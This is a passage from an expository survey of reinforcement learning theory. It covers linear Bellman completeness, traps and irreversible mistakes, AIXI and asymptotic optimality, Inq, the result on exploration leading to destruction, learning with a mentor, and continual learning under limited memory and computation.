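*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) instead assumes *linear Bellman completeness*. An agent can calculate the value of each current action from an estimate of the next step's values, assuming it will then choose the action with the highest estimate. Linear Bellman completeness requires that whenever the estimate is linear in the features, the calculated values are too. Linear MDPs satisfy this condition, as do some standard problems in control engineering.

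Optimism is hard to use here. The usual bonus is not a linear function of the features, so adding it to the values breaks the property the algorithm relies on. An agent could instead keep track of every value function that fits its data and act on the most favourable one, but finding that function is computationally intractable.

Mhammedi and colleagues avoid both difficulties by separating exploration from the search for reward. Their algorithm works forwards through the episode, building for each step a small set of policies whose average features can be combined to give those of any other policy. It can do this efficiently because actions have deterministic effects. Data from these few policies are enough to estimate how good every policy is, and the algorithm uses them to compute a nearly optimal one. An earlier method by Golowich and Moitra allowed random transitions, but its running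 time grew exponentially with the number of actions. The new algorithm can handle infinitely many actions, provided the agent can find the best action in a given state for any set of weights.

The assumption of linear Bellman completeness can fail when a feature is added. Ke and colleagues point out that their own assumption still holds however many features are added, so a designer who is unsure which features matter can include them all. In both papers, every episode starts afresh, so a bad action can reduce the agent's reward only until that episode ends.

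## Irreversible mistakes and fully general environments

An agent can recover from a mistake if the episode ends or if the environment has a way back. A *trap* is a situation that an agent cannot leave and that permanently lowers the reward it can reach. When an unknown environment may contain traps, even unlimited computation does not guarantee good results.

### Two buttons

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, once. In world A, the left button leads to a reward of 1 in every later step and the right button leads to 0. In world B, the rewards are swapped. Before pressing, the agent has no way to tell which world it is in.

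An agent that presses left with probability $p$ earns an average of $p$ per step in world A and $1-p$ in world B. At least one of these averages is no more than 1/2, so in that world the agent's regret after $T$ steps is at least $T/2$. More computation doesn't help because the agent gets evidence about which world it is in only after it has chosen. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that traps can rule out sublinear regret, meaning regret whose average per step shrinks to zero, even when there are only finitely many possible environments.

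Now add a safe option that pays $r$ in every step and leaves both buttons available. If the agent gives world A a probability of $q$, the left button is worth $q$ per step and the right button $1-q$. The agent should press the better-looking button if

$$\max(q,\,1-q)>r,$$

and otherwise take the safe option. The discount factor makes no difference, since all three rewards last for ever. Taking the safe option teaches the agent nothing, so its answer never changes.

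Let $r$ be 0.8. An agent with $q=0.7$ stays with the safe option forever, while an agent with $q=0.9$ presses the left button at once and, if it is in world B, gets nothing forever. Both agents reason perfectly and act differently only because they started with different priors.

### An agent for every computable environment

The guarantees for Markov decision processes require states to repeat, but in many environments they never do. As Cohen, Catt and Hutter observe in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), a chatbot never returns to an earlier state during a conversation with a person.

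*General reinforcement learning* is defined without states. In each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Their probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, an environment might give empty observations and a reward of 1 only when the agent's action, "prime" or "composite", correctly describes the current step number.

If $\gamma_k$ is the weight on the reward in step $k$, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after history $h_t$ is

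$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k.$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ puts all values between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1/2 at every step has a value of 1/2 under any discounting.

Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent for this setting, AIXI, in 2000. It applies the same idea as the Bayes-adaptive MDP to every computable environment. Its prior favours simple environments. If $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates environment $\nu$, then $\nu$ gets a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so ten extra bits reduce the weight to about a thousandth. AIXI follows the policy that maximises

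$$\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it learns. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, although others may do better in particular environments.

No program can compute AIXI's choices. Hutter described a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. Before acting, AIXItl searches through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate that reward. For each decision, it runs all of these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Under AIXI's prior, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that passes the proof test.

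AIXItl takes about $t\cdot2^l$ steps per decision, in addition to the initial search for proofs. For programs of up to 1,000 bits (125 bytes), that is about $10^{301}$ times as long as running one program. AIXItl is therefore computable but far from practical, and it still depends on the prior, as AIXI does.

### Why AIXI may never learn the best policy

AIXI's optimality holds on average over its own prior, so researchers looked for a standard that applies in every environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two. A policy $\pi$ is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment $\mu$ of a given class,

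$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\to 0,$$

where $V^*_\mu$ is the highest value that any policy could reach from the agent's current history. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if this difference goes to zero on average over time, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

Neither standard depends on how the agent reached its current situation. After pressing the wrong button, an agent gets 0 whatever it does, so it counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and consider it unavoidable in environments where mistakes cannot be undone.

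Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets this standard in all computable environments. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example. A safe action always pays 1/2. A risky action pays 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the risky action never paying, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each possible switching step $i=0,1,2,\dots$ With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at step 0 is worthwhile, since it raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least

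$$0.25\cdot1+0.75\cdot0.9\cdot0.5=0.5875.$$

Suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever pay is now only 1/103. Even if another try were certain to succeed in that case, it would be worth at most

$$\tfrac{1}{103}\cdot1+\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot0.45\approx0.455,$$

which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action. The agent never tries again. If the risky action starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent loses 1/2 in every step from then on. A bandit player that abandons a good coin after an early tails makes the same kind of mistake.

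### Priors that prevent exploration

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language. When the task is only to predict a sequence, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no such bound holds for AIXI.

The construction of a *dogmatic prior* starts with any computable policy, such as always taking the same action, and any universal prior, which gives some weight to every environment in the class. It adds an environment that behaves exactly as the original prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The added environment gets a weight of 1/2, and all the original weights are multiplied by $\varepsilon/2$, for a chosen number $\varepsilon$.

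While the agent follows the policy, nothing it sees can count against the added environment. After renormalising, the agent always gives that environment a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Any other action is therefore worth at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon},$$

so the agent follows the policy as long as the original prior predicts a value above $\varepsilon$ for it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent is 91 per cent sure of punishment and expects at most 0.091 from disobeying. It will put up with a policy worth 0.11 for ever, even if another would earn 0.99. This prior doesn't rule out any environment, and each of the original ones keeps a twentieth of its weight.

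An agent predicting random-looking bits could get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. It still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it never learns what the other actions would do. The threat doesn't change the behavior of an agent that cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter also note an exception for ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get back to every state. A Bayesian agent becomes strongly asymptotically optimal in these MDPs if its planning horizon keeps growing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to classes of environments that don't contain the agent's own mixture of predictions.

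*Pareto optimality* doesn't distinguish good agents from bad ones either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, some environment gives the policy a reward of 1 and the rival 0 at every step after they first act differently. In the same way, each of the two buttons is the better choice in some world.

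### How a random policy avoids an impossibility result

A Bayesian agent may explore too little, and one remedy is to add exploration. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discounting, exploring more can't make a deterministic agent strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down" always gives 0. Each time the agent plays "down", its value at that step is at least 0.05 below optimal. An agent whose value converges to the optimal value must therefore stop playing "down" after some step $T$. Now suppose a second environment is identical, except that the first "down" after $T$ unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at 0.5 when it could be 0.9.

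They also proved that no computable deterministic policy can be even weakly asymptotically optimal. An environment can run the agent's program and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program chooses. The agent then always gets 0, although another policy would always get 1.

An incomputable agent with ordinary discounting can be weakly asymptotically optimal. At step $n$, Lattimore and Hutter's agent starts a burst of about $\log n$ random actions with probability $1/n$. Otherwise it acts optimally for the first environment on a fixed list that agrees with everything it has seen. The bursts become rare enough not to affect the average, but long enough to reveal any better plan within the agent's horizon. If the weight on step $k$ is $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, because the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age and checking for better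 plans would take up too large a share of its time.

Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, explores without separate exploration phases. Because there are no episodes, the agent samples an environment, follows the best policy for it over one planning horizon, and then samples again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the expected difference from the optimal value goes to zero in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The agent may keep making bad mistakes forever, but the probability of making one at each step goes to zero over time.

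This is still not strong asymptotic optimality. Suppose the agent can receive a reward of 1/2 in every step or take a two-step detour that might have become more rewarding. Once it samples an environment in which the detour is better, it is committed to both steps. If the first step is unsuccessful, turning back has a value of 0.45 at a discount factor of 0.9, but the agent continues, which has a value of at most 0.405. This happens infinitely often, so the difference between the optimal value and the agent's value does not converge to zero.

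In 2019, Cohen, Catt and Hutter presented Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), which is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Their proof requires a *bounded horizon*, meaning the agent doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time. A constant discount factor below 1 satisfies this condition.

The earlier impossibility proof does not apply to Inq because Inq chooses at random when to explore. Suppose an agent plays "down" with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. On average, it does so about 14 times in the first million steps and 28 times in the first trillion, and it never stops. A deterministic agent loses the full 0.05 whenever it explores, but the value of a randomized policy at each step is an average over its random choices, so exploration lowers this agent's value at step $t$ by only about $0.05/t$, which goes to zero.

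Inq adjusts these probabilities to how much it has left to learn. It considers exploratory expeditions of every length $m$ and follows each with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,I\Big\},$$

where $I$ is the information it expects to gain from the expedition and $\eta$ is a constant. It makes a fresh random choice at every step of an expedition, so it is never committed to finishing one. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs.

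In the example with the risky action, a failed try at step 100 leaves a 1/103 chance that the action will yield a reward at some point. As time passes without another try, the information that a new try would provide rises towards 0.08 bits. A Bayesian agent doesn't try again because this information isn't worth the reward it would give up. Inq keeps a fixed minimum probability of trying as long as the information remains available, so it will eventually try again. Inq's prior has finite uncertainty, so the total information it can gain is finite and its exploration probability falls to zero.

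| Agent | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Best average value under its prior, but not weakly asymptotically optimal | Computable environments |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Weak asymptotic optimality | Deterministic computable environments, constant discount factor |
| Thompson sampling | Expected loss goes to zero, but not strongly asymptotically optimal | Countable class containing the true environment |
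| Inq | Strong asymptotic optimality | Computable environments, bounded horizon |

Inq is incomputable when it considers every computable environment, and no computable agent can match its guarantee. For smaller classes of environments, a program can run Inq or approximate it. In simulated 20×20 grids, an approximate version did about as well as another information-seeking agent and better than Thompson sampling.

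These guarantees don't limit how long the agent can take to start acting well, and the exploration they require can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues give a bandit example with 101 arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 100 steps, an agent that stays with arm 1 loses 1 in total compared with the best arm. Thompson sampling loses about 50, because it tries half the other arms on average before it finds the best one.

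### When trying everything is fatal

To perform well in the long run in every computable environment, an agent must keep testing actions that look terrible. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that this testing eventually leads a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either to disaster or to a position where it can no longer cause one.

To prove this, suppose the agent has tried some course of action only a finite number of times. Some computable environment agrees with everything the agent has seen, but gives the maximum reward for ever if the agent tries that course of action once more. The agent's guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent can't ignore the possibility. It must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

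The second step applies this to dangerous actions. If some course of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $n$ separate tries is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the chance of survival is 37 per cent after 100 tries and about 4 in 100,000 after 1,000. It goes to zero as the number of tries grows, so the agent can avoid destruction only if the opportunity disappears. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of opportunity incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents when the dangerous opportunity recurs often enough.

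The theorem assumes the true environment has no "heaven", meaning the agent's value doesn't approach the maximum of 1. An agent that kept receiving nearly the maximum reward would have no reason to explore further. According to Cohen and colleagues, the conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

The word "incapacitated" implies more than the theorem proves. The theorem treats the agent's opportunity to destroy itself as gone if no fixed minimum probability of destruction keeps recurring. Suppose the agent makes itself sturdier over time, so that its $n$th dangerous experiment destroys it with probability $1/(n+1)^2$. It then has a 50 per cent chance of surviving infinitely many such experiments. If it survives, the theorem classes it as unable to destroy itself, although it may have lost nothing that matters.

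The theorem also gives no timescale. An agent that takes one particular dangerous action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and has a 1 per cent chance of dying each time, has about a 75 per cent chance of surviving a trillion steps. But a real environment may contain many dangers, and the agent has to try them all.

The most important premise is that the agent must do well in every computable environment. If the designer rules out environments in which jumping off a cliff leads to paradise, the agent no longer has a reason to jump. But a smaller class of environments is not enough by itself. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves its guarantee for finite classes, among others, and so covers the two-button problem, which has only two worlds. An optimistic agent rejects any safe option with a reward below 1, presses a button, and meets the guarantee in either world.

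Cohen and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in dangerous environments. One of them wondered as a child whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough, but never tested it. On this view, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks reasonable.

### Recoverability and pessimism

One response is to define precisely which environments let an agent recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues call an environment *recoverable* if, for any policy, the best value still available after following it for $t$ steps approaches the best value available after acting optimally for $t$ steps, as $t$ grows. In recoverable environments, an agent whose expected loss goes to zero also has sublinear regret, provided its discounting meets some mild conditions. The two-button environment is not recoverable, because the values after a good press and a bad one always differ by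 1.

Recoverability is hard to satisfy when the discount factor is constant. If returning from a mistake always takes ten steps, the agent loses as much value at step one million as at step one, so mistakes would have to become easier to recover from over time. The condition is easier to meet if the agent's horizon grows, because a ten-step detour then matters less and less.

Another response is *pessimism*, in which the agent chooses the action with the best worst case among the environments it considers plausible. When both button worlds are plausible, each button has a worst case of 0, so a pessimistic agent prefers any safe option with a worst case above 0.

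The designer still has to decide what counts as plausible, and the agent's choice depends on both that cut-off and the prior. Suppose the agent ignores every world with a probability below 0.05. If world A has a probability of 0.94, the agent refuses to press even when the safe option yields only 0.01. If world A has a probability of 0.96, the agent ignores world B and presses even when the safe option yields 0.99, a gamble that a Bayesian agent would refuse.

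Some researchers instead restrict an agent to actions it can probably reverse. The agent then avoids the bad button but also the good one, since both have permanent effects.

### Learning with a mentor

If a mentor knows which button is good, the agent can solve the problem by asking one question. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* proves a regret bound for an agent that can ask for help this way, when the environment is one of finitely many MDPs with finitely many states. Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as taking an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there, a rule that doesn't help when states never repeat.

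Their own agent, Mentee, works in general computable environments. It explores only by handing control to the mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward under its beliefs. With a bounded horizon, its value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, and Mentee may surpass it.

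Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10×10 grid where some squares held rewards and others held traps that gave −30 for ever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee averaged more reward than Inq, Thompson sampling, another exploring agent and the mentor itself, and it handed over control in 6.7 per cent of steps. The proof doesn't guarantee safety, because Mentee can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes the square is safe.

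Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, bound the total risk. In each round of their model, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities over all $T$ rounds is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

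A bandit algorithm that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds has an average error of 1 per cent, which may be excellent. But if each mistake were fatal, the agent would not survive the first. Plaut and colleagues therefore set a much stricter target than sublinear regret: the agent's total regret must go to zero as $T$ grows, and so must the share of rounds in which it asks for help.

An assumption called *local generalisation* lets the agent learn from the mentor. If the mentor's action was right for input $x'$, using it for input $x$ increases the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. The agent doesn't need to know $L$.

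Even so, the goal is impossible in general. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into a million sections, each with its own right action. Over 100 million rounds, an agent that asks 10,000 questions learns the right action for at most 1 per cent of the sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. With $L=1$, a wrong action has an average risk of one in four million, but over all the rounds these risks add up to about 12. The agent's chance of survival is then roughly 4 in a million, whereas a perfect mentor would be certain to survive.

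The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers it when the policy's action differs from the mentor's. Each round, the algorithm picks a candidate at random according to the weights, which makes errors rare. To limit the harm from each error, it takes the candidate's action only if the mentor has chosen that action for a similar input, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks the mentor in a small, random share of rounds to keep the weights accurate.

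If an input consists of $n$ numbers, then up to constants and logarithms the regret is at most

$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}$$

and the number of questions is at most

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

For a million rounds and $n=1$, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. For $n=10$, they give a regret of about 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the agent asks in most rounds and the bound on its risk is too weak to be of much use. The bound is also relative to the mentor, so it doesn't ensure safety if the mentor is dangerous.

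The model evaluates the agent only on the inputs it meets, not on whether other actions would have led it somewhere better. Plaut and colleagues therefore posed the open problem of whether an agent in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets can keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear when it has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) continues this work. Part of its argument turns the problem of avoiding catastrophe into *active learning*, in which a learner chooses which examples someone should label. It also considers the sum of the risks, interpreted as total irreversible damage, as an alternative to the probability of a single catastrophe.

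A mentor makes learning less dangerous but doesn't reduce the computation it takes. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has to compare every policy in a list that approximates the whole class. If the class has a VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) of $d=10$, the guaranteed upper bound on the list's length is about $10^{56}$ for a million rounds and $n=1$. They also leave open whether a faster algorithm can give the same protection.

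## Lifelong learning on a fixed computing budget

An agent that never stops learning keeps collecting data, but its processor doesn't get any faster. If it reread its whole history before each action, every decision would take longer than the last. It therefore has to act on a summary and discard the rest. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) treats this limit as the source of the main difficulties of lifelong learning.

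### Average reward with a limit on computation

They propose a single objective for a lifelong learner. Its policy $\pi$ should maximise the long-run average reward,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_{t+1}\Big],$$

subject to a limit on computation in each step. The "lim inf" means that if the average keeps rising and falling, only the lowest level to which it keeps returning counts. The objective resembles bounded optimality, with average reward as the measure of success. Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave the type of limit open, since the bottleneck could be arithmetic, memory or communication between processors. Their analysis mostly assumes a fixed number of arithmetic operations per step.

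A known weakness of average reward is that it ignores any finite period of bad decisions. Kumar and colleagues argue that this matters less in lifelong learning. If the environment keeps changing, a slow learner loses reward after every change, which lowers its average.

The paper also considers an agent that always picks the first option for 10,000 steps and then behaves like the best agent with the same memory. To know when to switch, it must pass through 10,000 different memory states. It can't return to any of them later, because it would then repeat part of its bad start. If extra memory always helps, an agent that used those states would earn a higher average reward. This argument rules out the late starter, but the difference in reward can be tiny. An agent with 20 bits of memory has more than a million memory states, so the late start wastes only about 1 per cent of them.

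### From limited computation to limited memory

The agent's summary of its past has to be small enough to update at every step. Even a count of heads in repeated coin flips eventually becomes too large for an agent with fixed memory, which must then start rounding. After a million flips, the count has a million and one possible values and takes about 20 bits to store, and the number of bits keeps growing with more flips.

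In practice, a limit on computation also limits memory. A neural network normally uses all its parameters for every prediction and update, so a larger network needs more arithmetic per step. An agent can store records in a database instead, but a larger database takes longer to search. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that limited computation doesn't necessarily limit memory. An agent could keep everything and look at a few randomly chosen records in each step.

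They divide an agent's prediction error into two parts. One comes from information that was in the history but is missing from the summary, and the other from poor use of the information in the summary. They prove that the summary can't reduce prediction error by more than the amount of information it holds. An agent with one bit of memory can therefore improve on an uninformed prediction by at most one bit, however much it has seen.

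The later analysis assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its summary, which removes the second part of the error. But that part includes much of what makes planning hard, such as searching through an enormous number of possible futures. The theory is therefore more informative about the effects of limited memory than about the effects of limited computation.

### Regret that never goes away

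UCRL2 and similar algorithms reduce the average regret per step to zero as data accumulate. An agent with little memory may never achieve this. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the environment produces a sequence of bits, and each bit differs from the previous one with a fixed probability $p$. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2. An agent with enough memory soon learns which value $p$ has, and then predicts 90 per cent of the bits correctly.

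Now suppose the agent has only one bit of memory. If it stores the latest bit, it has no room for evidence about $p$, so it assumes the more likely value and always predicts a repeat. Averaged over the two possible values of $p$, it is right 74 per cent of the time. If $p$ is 0.9, it is wrong 90 per cent of the time, however long it runs.

Kumar and colleagues describe storing the latest bit as the optimal solution, but with these numbers a different rule is slightly better. The agent stores its prediction and, after each mistake, keeps it with probability 0.3 and otherwise replaces it with the latest bit. Keeping the old prediction helps when $p$ is 0.9, which is also when mistakes are much more common. This rule raises the average to about 75 per cent. The regret persists because no rule with one bit of memory can be right 90 per cent of the time in both cases.

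A small agent may also need to keep learning in a world that follows fixed rules. Kumar and colleagues give the example of electricity prices that follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. Suppose each season lasts 180 days, and a forecaster scores 0.9 per day if it knows the current pattern and 0.5 if it doesn't. The forecaster needs ten days to learn a pattern and can store only one at a time.

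| Forecaster | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learns one pattern and stops | 0.70 |
| Relearns the pattern every season | 0.88 |
| Has room for both patterns | 0.90 |

The small forecaster should never stop learning, but the larger one can stop once it knows both patterns. Whether a problem requires continual learning can therefore depend on the agent's size as well as on the environment.

David Abel and colleagues proposed a formal definition of continual reinforcement learning in 2023. As Kumar and colleagues summarise it, the definition starts from a fixed set of policies and interprets the agent as searching among them. An agent converges if it settles permanently on one policy, and a continual learner is an agent that never converges. Whether an agent counts as a continual learner therefore depends on the chosen set. For example, if the set contains only a winter rule and a summer rule,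 the larger forecaster keeps switching between them and is a continual learner. The same forecaster has converged if the set also contains the rule "use the current season's pattern".

### Tracking a drifting signal

An agent with limited memory has to balance keeping old information against taking in new information. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Kumar and colleagues work it out for an agent that predicts noisy readings of a slowly changing quantity, such as a temperature. The true value $\theta$ and the reading $Y$ follow

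$$\theta_{t+1}=\eta\,\theta_t+V_{t+1},\qquad Y_{t+1}=\theta_t+W_{t+1}.$$

$V$ and $W$ are random, and $\eta$ measures how long the true value persists. With $\eta$ close to 1 it drifts slowly, and with $\eta=0$ it is new in every step. The agent stores one number, $U$, and moves it part of the way towards each reading:

$$U_{t+1}=U_t+\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-U_t)+Q_{t+1}.$$

The step size $\alpha$ determines how far it moves. $Q$ is the rounding error from storing the number in limited memory, and the analysis treats this error as random noise.

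Each update can lose information in two ways. *Forgetting* is the loss of useful information that was in the old estimate but is in neither the new estimate nor the latest reading. *Implasticity* is the failure to take in useful information from the latest reading. The table applies the formulas for these losses to $\eta=0.9$, reading noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a memory of 2 nats (about 2.9 bits). Errors are in nats per prediction.

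| Step size | Error from forgetting | Error from implasticity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.59 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 1.00 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0.054 |

With small steps, the agent forgets almost nothing but adapts much too slowly. With a step size of 1, it discards its old estimate each time, but it still can't store the new reading exactly because it has to round it.

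The best step size satisfies

$$x+\frac1x=\eta+\frac1\eta+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\frac1\eta-\eta\Big),\qquad x=1-\alpha,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reading noise. For $\sigma=0.5$, the best step size is 0.59 when $\eta$ is 0.9, 0.47 when it is 0.95 and 0.25 when it is 0.99. If the true value changes more slowly, old readings stay useful for longer, so the agent should average over more of them.

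The amount of memory doesn't appear in this equation. One might expect an agent with less memory to need a different step size, but Kumar and colleagues prove that it doesn't. With a capacity of $C$ nats, the share of the next reading's variance that the agent can predict is

$$R^2(\alpha)\,\big(1-e^{-2C}\big),$$

where $R^2(\alpha)$ is the share it could predict with unlimited memory. The limit reduces this share by the same factor at every step size, so the same step size remains best. One bit of memory preserves 75 per cent of the agent's predictive power by this measure, and two bits preserve 94 per cent. With $\eta=0.9$, an agent with unlimited memory can predict 56 per cent of the variance, and an agent with one bit can predict 42 per cent.

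This result assumes that the agent always rounds as finely as its memory allows. If the rounding noise has a fixed size instead, the best step size grows with the noise. The agent must also know $\eta$ to calculate the best step size. It can adjust the step size as it learns, but the numbers it needs for this also take up memory, which Kumar and colleagues point out their analysis doesn't include.

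### When forgetting does no harm

Researchers often test continual learners on past tasks, which penalises all forgetting. When the objective is average reward, forgetting matters only if the agent will need the information again and cannot quickly relearn it.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They scrambled the pixels and labels differently for each task, so learning one task helped little with another. The first task returned at every second position in the sequence, and the others appeared only once. Each test sequence drew on 100 such tasks with 400 images each. At each step, the network received 16 new images, combined them with 16 stored ones and made one update.

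One agent could store a million examples and another only 1,000. When each task lasted 2,000 steps, the second agent quickly forgot the tasks that never returned, but its average accuracy was similar to the first agent's.

A third agent erased its network and its stored examples after every task. This reduced its accuracy noticeably when tasks lasted 2,000 steps but only slightly when they lasted 20,000, because relearning then took up a small part of each task. Erasing everything helped very small networks. A network with ten units in each hidden layer got worse over time if it kept its old parameters.

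These experiments show that forgetting can be harmless, but not how often it is. The tasks were designed to have almost nothing in common, whereas a real assistant or robot can often reuse old skills. The erasing agent also reset itself exactly when the task changed, and an agent outside a laboratory may not be able to detect that change. Each result is an average over three runs.

### Exploration when knowledge expires

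What an agent learns about an arm in an ordinary bandit problem stays true. When the environment changes, the value of exploring depends on how long the information will remain useful, which Kumar and colleagues call its *durability*.

They illustrate this with two coins that pay 1 for heads. Coin 1 lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Coin 2 either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. At each step, a new coin chosen the same way replaces coin 2 with probability $q$.

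If $q$ is 0.001, an agent that has just seen tails maximises its average reward by switching to coin 1 and trying coin 2 again about 128 steps later. The chance that coin 2 is good by then is only 6 per cent, and a failed try gives up an expected reward of 0.8. But a good coin gives 0.2 more reward per step than coin 1, and coin 2 would then land heads about 2,000 times on average before the next tails, since half of the replacement coins are good too. This policy averages about 0.894 per step, compared with 0.8 for an agent that never tries coin 2.

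If $q$ is 0.999, a flip of coin 2 gives almost no information about the next one, so the agent should always flip coin 1. The threshold is $q=0.25$, above which coin 2 lasts fewer than four steps on average and testing it is never worthwhile.

Coin 2 is a restless arm. A learner that wants the best long-run average can return less and less often to a coin that doesn't change, but if a coin changes at a steady rate, the learner should keep returning to it at a steady rate.

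If the agent doesn't know the replacement rate $q$, it should also try to learn it. Each coin is soon replaced, but $q$ stays the same, so information about $q$ stays useful longer than information about any one coin.

Thompson sampling does not account for the durability of information. The values it draws for uncertain arms vary widely, so it keeps testing those arms even if the results will soon be out of date. *Predictive sampling*, which Yueyang Liu, Benjamin Van Roy and Kuang Xu introduced in 2023, makes the draws less variable when information expires sooner. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, each arm's average reward drifts like the signal in the tracking example. The table shows the variance their formula gives for the draws for an arm the agent has never tried.

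| Persistence $\eta$ | Thompson sampling | Predictive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 |

At $\eta=1$ nothing changes and the two methods are identical. At $\eta=0$, predictive sampling simply plays the arm with the highest estimate.

Kumar and colleagues ran both methods for 200 steps on two arms, at five values of $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Predictive sampling earned more on average at every value, and its advantage was larger when information was less durable. It also chose the arm with the higher estimate more often. Both agents knew exactly how fast the arms drifted, which predictive sampling needed to know to adjust its exploration. The test didn't impose a tight limit on computation, so it supports the claim about durability but not the broader claim about limited agents.

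Another case study used a Markov decision process with ten states and three actions, whose transition probabilities occasionally changed. The agent estimated the value of every action in every state, and added a small bonus to every estimate at each step. Actions it hadn't tried for a while therefore became more attractive until it tried them again. The best bonus was larger when the environment changed more often, but the best step size was 0.2 in both environments tested.

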